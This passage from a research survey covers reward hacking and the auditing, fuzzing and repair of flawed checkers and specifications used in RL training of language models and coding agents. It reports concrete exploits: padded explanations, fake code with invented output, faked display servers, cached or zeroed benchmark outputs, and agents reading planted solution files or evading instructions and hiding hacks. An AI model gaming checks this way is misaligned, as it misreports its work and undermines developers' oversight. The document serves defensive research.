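| Are the cited features sufficient? | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 | hacked |
| Recall only | 0.193 | 0.692 | hacked |
| Is the stated decision right? | 0.453 | 0.714 | stopped learning |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | 0.821 | slightly diluted |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 | diluted |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | 0.641 | diluted |
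| Confuses similar features | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 | mostly harmless |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 | harmless |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 | harmless |

The clearest hacking occurred with the checker that tested sufficiency. In one run, the policy's score from this checker on held-out requests reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to add irrelevant features to its explanations, because adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was 0.55, but the checker scored it 1. The explanations did not get longer as the policy added features, so tracking length would not have revealed the problem.

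Checking only the stated decision failed in a different way. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so all the responses in a group usually got the same reward, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. By contrast, a checker with a missing rule often scored explanations far too low but still ranked them in nearly the right order, and GRPO mostly uses the ranking.

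### Selection error and what did not replicate

*Selection error* is the probability that a scorer scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true rewards differ, with ties counting as half an error. A scorer that always gives the same score has a selection error of 0.5. Arunkumar and colleagues measured it on explanations written for the purpose, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, so they didn't need a trained policy.

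They define the damage as the final true reward under the exact checker minus the final true reward under the flawed one. In their main set of runs, it roughly followed

$$\text{damage} \approx k \times (\text{selection error}) \times (\text{share of steps that changed the policy})$$

with $k = 1.81$ for *optimistic* checkers, which score too high on average, and $k = 0.77$ for *pessimistic* ones. For one run with the sufficiency checker, the formula gives $1.81 \times 0.209 \times 0.547 \approx 0.21$, and the actual damage was 0.204. An optimistic checker probably does more harm because it rewards a bad habit that the policy can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good work.

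The researchers fitted this formula after seeing the results, and its constants did not replicate in a second implementation with other software and an additional model. The sufficiency checker again did damage in all ten new runs, and the damage was clear in seven. But it ranged from only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 before. The values of $k$ fell to about 0.57 and 0.18. Optimistic checkers still did more damage for the same selection error, but there were too few data to estimate how much more. Neither the number of trainable parameters nor the numerical precision explained the difference between the two implementations, and its cause remains unknown.

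Selection error can be measured for any scorer, and developers already measure something close to it for learned reward models, namely one minus accuracy on pairs of responses. Such an audit can warn only about the kinds of bad responses that someone thought to include. These probes contained padded explanations, so they exposed the weakness that the policy later exploited. The fixed answers on which Huang and colleagues tested their judge contained no gibberish, so that test could not show how the judge would score it.

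Even the exact oracle depends on a human choice to combine precision and recall with $F_1$. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real policies, the padding model had the highest average $F_1$, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained on the exact reward. The differences could be due to chance. Still, $F_1$ barely penalises padding on these policies, so it is doubtful as a definition of a good explanation.

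### Random errors and systematic ones

A checker that errs at random is much less dangerous than these figures suggest, because a policy cannot learn to trigger errors that are unrelated to its responses. If a checker flips 20% of its verdicts at random, a correct response still passes 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so correct responses still earn more reward on average.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this on short Python exercises. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for a whole group of responses with probability $\epsilon$, which reverses all the advantages in that group. The average advantage is then $1 - 2\epsilon$ times the normal one, so at $\epsilon = 20\%$ it keeps its sign and 60% of its size.

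An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.890 with accurate tests. The average loss was under 1 percentage point at inversion rates of up to 20%, and 2.0 points at 30%. These losses are smaller than the uncertainty, since at 20% the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. From 40% upwards, the score dropped substantially.

The pattern of the noise mattered as well as its rate. Inverting 10% of whole groups left the model's best score at 0.891, but inverting 10% of individual responses reduced it to 0.864. Plesner and colleagues based this comparison on only a few runs. They also drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, so their main experiment did not test a checker that always makes the same mistake.

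Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced that kind of mistake in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors only delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format also only delayed learning, because the models stopped using the format and then learned normally.

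Systematically accepting wrong answers was worse. When the checker accepted near misses, the models improved at first and then stalled. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer they gave. Nearly all responses then earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from.

In other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened their answers with it, did mostly correct arithmetic and stalled below the level reached with normal training. When it was "python", their true score fell to almost zero. They wrote Python-like code that was never run, followed by an invented output. In one example, the model answered about −33.05 when the correct answer was 79.637.

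The two words create the same flaw in the checker but differ in the habits that a model associates with them. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's overall error rate before training cannot predict the outcome. In one comparison, a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the true answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides, and so made more mistakes, caused only a plateau.

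Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as a way to solve this problem. In their own task, it separates harmful from harmless checkers better than an error rate would. But it would probably not distinguish "Certainly" from "python", since inserting either word into the same set of wrong answers would corrupt the ranking equally. Predicting the collapse requires a trial run, because only that can show what the model will do to earn the reward.

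The studies also seem to disagree about which errors are worse. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) added random errors to the rewards for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that rejecting correct answers did more damage than accepting wrong ones. That result need not conflict with the results for systematic errors, because random acceptance gives a policy no pattern to exploit. GSM8K is also easy for current models, so there are more correct answers to reject than wrong ones to accept. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, wrongly rejecting 20% of the correct ones changes 16 rewards, while wrongly accepting 20% of the incorrect ones changes four.

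The results on how much random noise a policy can tolerate are harder to reconcile. When Arunkumar and colleagues' checker misread each feature 15% of the time, the policy ended up worse than it began, but Plesner and colleagues found almost no loss at that rate. This is partly because the rates measure different things. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one affects $1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\%$ of explanations. The training algorithm matters too. In an earlier version of the experiment, which did not limit the size of each update, the same noise drove the true reward down to 0.083.

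Few of the errors developers face are random in this sense. Exceptions include tests that fail intermittently and time limits that depend on how busy a machine is. A weak specification accepts the same wrong program every time, and a test suite always omits the same inputs. A learned reward model tends to give similar scores to similar text, so if it overrates one flattering answer, it will probably overrate others. The reassuring results about noise therefore apply to only a small part of the problem for either kind of scorer.

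## Finding and repairing a checker's errors

A systematic error in a checker rewards the same mistake every time. Because the error is consistent, developers can reproduce it and find its cause. Moya and colleagues' audits correct the policy but leave the faulty checker in place. Repairing the checker removes the reward for the mistake. Repair works if developers find the error before the policy has learned to depend on it, and if the repaired checker still accepts correct work.

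### Attacking the checker before training

Software testers often look for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running a program on many strange inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied this to checkers. Ray wrote a deliberately buggy checker and a stricter one for each of three tasks: arithmetic, short Python functions, and *tool calls*, the structured messages a model uses to operate other software. A program then generated many kinds of wrong responses and ran both checkers on them. If only the buggy checker accepts a response, the response points to a missing test.

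The buggy arithmetic checker took the first number in a response as the answer. For 12 + 7, it would accept "19 is close, but the final answer is 21". It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut the number of wrong responses accepted to 28. Rejecting responses with contradictory answers did not change that number, and comparing numbers more exactly cut it to zero. The procedure runs on an ordinary computer.

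Ray planted these bugs, so the rates don't show how buggy real checkers are, and a rate of zero means only that the checker accepted none of the wrong responses that were generated. Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source answer checker. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker built on SymPy, an algebra library, accepted none of the 60. Both accepted all 40 correct responses. But the stricter checker could not parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify, so it would probably reject more correct answers in unusual formats.

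A perfect result can also be misleading. A third open-source checker accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them.

Ray then searched a fixed list of response templates, guided only by the buggy checker's rewards. For arithmetic, the search found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all of them. A real policy would usually take longer, because it isn't choosing from a short list full of exploits. Still, if a bug is this easy to find, a developer who waits for training to reveal it will find out only after the checker has rewarded the exploit many times.

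Zhang looked for weak test suites rather than bugs in the checker's code. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model and ran both the original tests and the much larger suite on each. An exercise's *leakiness* is the share of programs that fail the larger suite among those that pass the original tests. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the larger suite, the leakiness is 40%.

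Leakiness predicted where training would reward failing programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 means the two orderings match perfectly). With two other small models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. The audit is weakest on hard exercises. For each model, one exercise had a measured leakiness of zero, yet more than half of its rewarded programs failed the larger suite. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these exercises only one to four times in 16, too few to reveal the problem. Accepted errors also outnumber correct responses most easily on hard tasks.

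The audit needs a stronger test suite, and a developer who has one could train on it instead. The audit is therefore most useful when the stronger check is too slow or expensive to run on every response. The stronger check can also be wrong. Zhang first estimated that 69% of the rewarded programs that failed the larger suite had real bugs, but the estimate fell to 48% as successive reviews found more failures that were not caused by bugs in the program.

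### A weaker model that attacks and repairs

An agent's environment has more to attack than an answer checker does. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited 1,860 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They told three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to pass each task's checker without doing the task. Without seeing the checker's code, the models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 tasks (53%) in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. A judge model decided which passes were exploits, and people who reviewed the first 49 exploitable tasks found no false alarms. These percentages measure how many tasks a model can exploit when told to, not how often models cheat unprompted.

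Many tasks had several weaknesses. In one, the agent was supposed to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. It could pass by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that looked like a display server, or by replacing the command that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines. Blocking one of these exploits would leave the other two available.

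Zeng and colleagues therefore alternate attack and repair. They first move the checker to a separate machine, run a reference solution to see which files it changes, and copy only files of that kind from the agent's machine for checking. A fairly weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then goes through up to 15 rounds:

1. As attacker, it reads the checker's code and makes up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. A judge model confirms that a pass was an exploit.
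2. As repairer, it studies the exploit and changes the checker, the agent's workspace or the list of files to copy.
3. A reviewer rejects changes that weaken the checks or alter the task. Known legitimate solutions must still pass, and a new agent that has seen neither the checker nor the reference solution must be able to solve the task.
4. If the repair passes all three tests, the repaired checker becomes the target of the next attack.

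One task in the KernelBench benchmark was to write a faster program for averaging numbers on a graphics processor. After three repairs to protect the reference program and its outputs, the attacker submitted code that returned correct results during the correctness test but zeros during the speed test. The repairer made the checker test every timed result. Every timed run used the same input, so the attacker then submitted code that computed the answer once and stored it. The next repair gave each run a new input, and three further attacks failed.

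### How well the repairs hold

The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than Luna, did on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks before and after these repairs. Each figure is the share of attempts that succeeded.

| State of the checker | Legitimate attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with a list of known exploits | Attacks with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
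| On a separate machine | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Moving the checker stopped most of the known exploits, which mainly replace programs that the checker runs. It did almost nothing against an attacker that could read the checker's code. The repairs helped against such an attacker, but Opus 5 still beat 73 of the 102 checkers at least once in three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat worse, succeeding in 49.3% and 40.2% of attempts when they could read the code.

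A policy normally can't read the checker during training, so the attacks without help are closer to training conditions. By round 15, they succeeded on 18 of the 102 tasks. If every attempt had the same 12.1% chance of success, three attempts per task would have succeeded on about 33 tasks (32%). The remaining weaknesses were therefore concentrated in a few tasks, which developers could leave out of training. But a training run makes far more than three attempts at each task, and it reinforces any that succeed.

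On Terminal-Bench, each of the three models' legitimate success rates stayed within about two percentage points of the original after the repairs. Without tests of the repairs, Opus 5's legitimate success rate fell to 71.2%, and attacks that used the checker's code still succeeded 57.5% of the time. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 known solutions to a task, but a new solution failed because it needed a file that the repair no longer copied. The repairer then added it to the list of files to copy.

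The drop in legitimate success rates was larger on SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, and Opus 5's from 95.3% to 90.3%. Some of this drop may reflect more accurate checking, because the rates count everything the checker accepts, and the original checkers may have accepted some honest but wrong attempts.

The loop cost about $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, not counting some of the calls to judge and reviewer models. At the SETA price, repairing 10,000 tasks would cost about $16,500. A cheaper method, which collected up to 15 attacks in advance and then made one repair, cost $0.24 per Terminal-Bench task. Attacks collected in advance can't reveal weaknesses in the repair. With the same tests applied to this method's repairs, attacks made with access to the checker's code still succeeded 83.3%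 of the time, compared with 63.1% for the full loop.

### Repairing the checker during training

Zeng and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired tasks. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents while repairing their checkers. They argue that repairs made before training miss exploits that appear only as the policy improves. When an agent exploits a checker, the agent keeps the reward, and their system patches the checker while training continues.

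Letting the agent keep the reward avoids training it to hide its hacks. A penalty for detected hacks also rewards hacks that escape detection, and OpenAI found that a model penalised for revealing its plans went on hacking without writing them down. Once the checker is patched, the exploit no longer passes, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. Discarding the affected tasks would also remove the hacks, but Lu and colleagues note that exploits appear earliest on the hardest problems, so developers would lose the tasks from which the agent could learn most.

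Across 20 GRPO experiments, online repair reduced the hacking rate over all of training from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new tasks that the policy solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Online repair also did better than applying penalties, discarding attempts, or repairing the checkers only before training.

This is the most direct evidence that a checker's errors can be repaired faster than they are exploited. The main doubt is about detection, since a system can patch only the exploits it notices. If the 0.06% figure came from the same detector, it would exclude any exploits the detector missed. The improvement on new tasks is harder to explain by undetected exploits.

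### Loopholes planted on purpose

A developer can't tell from training logs alone which accepted responses are wrong. One way to find out is to plant a loophole and record which agents use it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder called `admin` to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The folder contains the task's reference solution and tests. A monitoring program records any access to those files, so no judge model has to decide whether an agent cheated.

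The researchers ran five models on every task with five different instructions, for a total of 2,225 runs costing about $2,500. With no extra instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and telling it not to access solution or test files reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of runs with no extra instruction, 59.8% with the general warning, and 16.3% when the instruction named the folder. In one run with that last instruction, the open model GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts, then reasoned that the instruction banned reading the files but not running them.

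The rates without any instruction are hard to interpret because the folder's README describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them. In one case, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had used them and offered to redo the task. The rates after a warning are better evidence of cheating, but they are minimums because the monitor can't detect an agent that passes by some other trick.

Planted loopholes measure how often a model takes one kind of shortcut. They can't show whether the checker has other flaws, and how often a model takes one kind of shortcut doesn't reliably predict how often it takes others. Among four models that Roth and colleagues also ran on *ImpossibleBench*, GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often but cheated least often on the contradictory tests. All four cheated on at least 78% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks they tried, and on at most 2% of those in a third benchmark,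 EvilGenie.

### Testing a specification

Even a sound, secure checker can accept wrong outputs if its specification is weak. But developers can test a specification much as they test a program. It should accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, and it should not be *vacuous*, or true of every output. For a sorting function given [2, 2, 1], the specification should accept [1, 2, 2] and reject altered versions of it.

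| Specification | [1, 2, 2] | [] | [1, 2] | [2, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Each item larger than the last | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Ordered | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Ordered, with the same members | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Ordered permutation | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

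Only the last specification passes all four tests. A single example exposes every flaw here because the input contains a repeated number. With [3, 1, 2], the specification "each item larger than the last" would have accepted the right output, and its flaw would have gone unnoticed.

Developers can use such tests to reward a model for writing good specifications. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. At first, they rewarded a specification if it compiled and Dafny could prove that the program met it. The models learned to leave out whatever was hard to prove. More of their specifications passed verification, but fewer were as strong as the reference specifications.

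Their repair adds a reward if Dafny can prove that the new specification is at least as strong as the reference. Write $P$ for a precondition and $Q$ for a postcondition. Dafny must prove two claims:

$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}} \qquad\quad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}})$$

To earn the reward, a new specification must cover every input the reference covers and, on those inputs, allow only outputs the reference also allows. Suppose the reference for a function that finds the largest number in a list requires the result to be at least as large as every item. A specification that adds "and the result is in the list" earns the reward, while one with a vacuous postcondition, which allows any output, does not.

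With this reward, the quality of the specifications stopped falling, though a slightly smaller share passed verification. On programs that chain several functions together, reinforcement learning raised the share of a 14-billion-parameter model's specifications that passed verification from 8.3% to 14.0%, and the share at least as strong as the reference from 4.7% to 7.7%.

The method needs a reference specification for every program, and a language model wrote these references. If a reference is vacuous, a vacuous specification gets the full reward, and one that improves on the reference gets nothing extra. For one program that searches a list for a name, the reference required only that a match exist if the program reports one, so a program that never reported a match would satisfy it.

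Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, replaced the reference specification with tests. A language model proposes inputs, the existing program produces the right outputs, and the language model alters those outputs. The reward has four parts, each available only if the response has passed the earlier stages:

- 0.05 if the response contains usable Dafny code.
- 0.15 if the code compiles.
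- 0.30 if Dafny proves that the program meets the specification.
- Up to 0.50 for the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

For the search program, the reference specification rejected two of eight altered outputs. A model trained with the reward from *Re:Form* wrote a specification that rejected five, and a model trained with SpecRL wrote one that rejected all eight.

SpecRL gives no reward for a vacuous specification. Without this rule, a vacuous specification that passed verification would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. SpecRL also gives no reward to a response that changes the program or uses `assume`. Ma and colleagues' integrity audit checks for both.

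After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model's specifications for programs from coding contests passed verification on 10.4% of attempts, up from about 5.4%, though most attempts still failed. The average share of altered outputs they rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3%, compared with 17.6% for the reward from *Re:Form*. Verification is still essential, because a specification that rejects everything would score perfectly on altered outputs alone. When the researchers removed the verification stage, a smaller model's specifications rejected more altered outputs, but fewer of them passed verification than before training.

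Writing 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250. Training four models took about 3,160 GPU hours, and scoring responses took up nearly half of each training step.

SpecRL needs a working program as its reference because it counts whatever the program returns as right. If the reference were the cowbell program that Tan found, which returns 0 for every input, every test would have 0 as its "right" output, and the specification "the result is 0" would get full marks. To catch that error, developers would need outputs from a solution they already trust, such as one the contest accepted.

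### Repairing a rule and retraining a reward model

When a policy exploits a learned reward model, developers can collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, as Wolf and colleagues did in four rounds. But the repair may not last. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, points out that further training of the policy changes the data that the new reward model has to score.

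When developers repair a rule in a checker, the repair lasts and they can state exactly what they changed, as with the bugs in proof kernels. For example, once a checker gives every timed run a new input, storing one answer will never pass, however the policy changes.

A reward model can score a new task without any changes, while a checker often needs a new specification or new tests. A repair to a checker is therefore more useful when more tasks share the repaired part. A better postcondition for the cowbell problem helps only with that problem, but a fix to the Lean kernel protects every Lean proof, since they all rely on it. KernelBench tasks share much of their checking code, and Zeng and colleagues let the attackers and repairers on different tasks share notes.

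Developers can automate some of this work. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent writes the checkers. On one benchmark, the system's verdicts agreed with the official checker's at 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.73 for the best alternative. However, agreement with an official checker is less informative if that checker is unreliable. *Veritas* also reports that one exploit earned full marks on Terminal-Bench and two versions of SWE-bench without solving any tasks, because the official checkers ran their tests on machines that the agent or its patch could alter and accepted the results.

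### Whether the contest ends

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that checkers for coding agents will always have to improve along with the policy. Nobody can measure human intent directly, so every checker only approximates it, and a stronger policy will find the places where the approximation fails. The history of benchmarks supports this argument. *Veritas* reports that Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro and a third benchmark all went through the same cycle of release, outside audit and repair. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) adds that blocking one exploit forces the attacker to reveal others that were not visible before.

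The argument that repairs converge is that a fixed checker for a fixed task has a limited number of weaknesses, and each repair that introduces no new ones reduces that number. For a task like sorting, where developers can state everything they want from the output, they can eventually finish the repairs. Zeng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since attacks became less successful with every set of rounds, even when the attacking models were stronger than the repairer. Lu and colleagues' near-zero rate of hacking suggests that repairs can also fix weaknesses as fast as a policy finds them during training.

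However, falling rates may never reach zero. Between rounds 5 and 15, the success rate of Opus 5's unaided attacks fell by only one percentage point. A repairer also can't fix an exploit that neither it nor its attacker understands. The gap between Luna and Opus 5 may be small compared with the gap between today's repairers and future policies.

The two positions mostly concern different parts of a checker. Convergence is plausible for the parts that many tasks share, such as a proof kernel or the code that runs tests, because developers can keep trying to break the same code for years. The argument for an endless contest is stronger for specifications and tests, because developers keep adding tasks and each needs its own definition of success. When developers can't make such a check exact, Arunkumar and colleagues recommend erring towards rejection, because over-generous checkers did more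 damage in their experiments.
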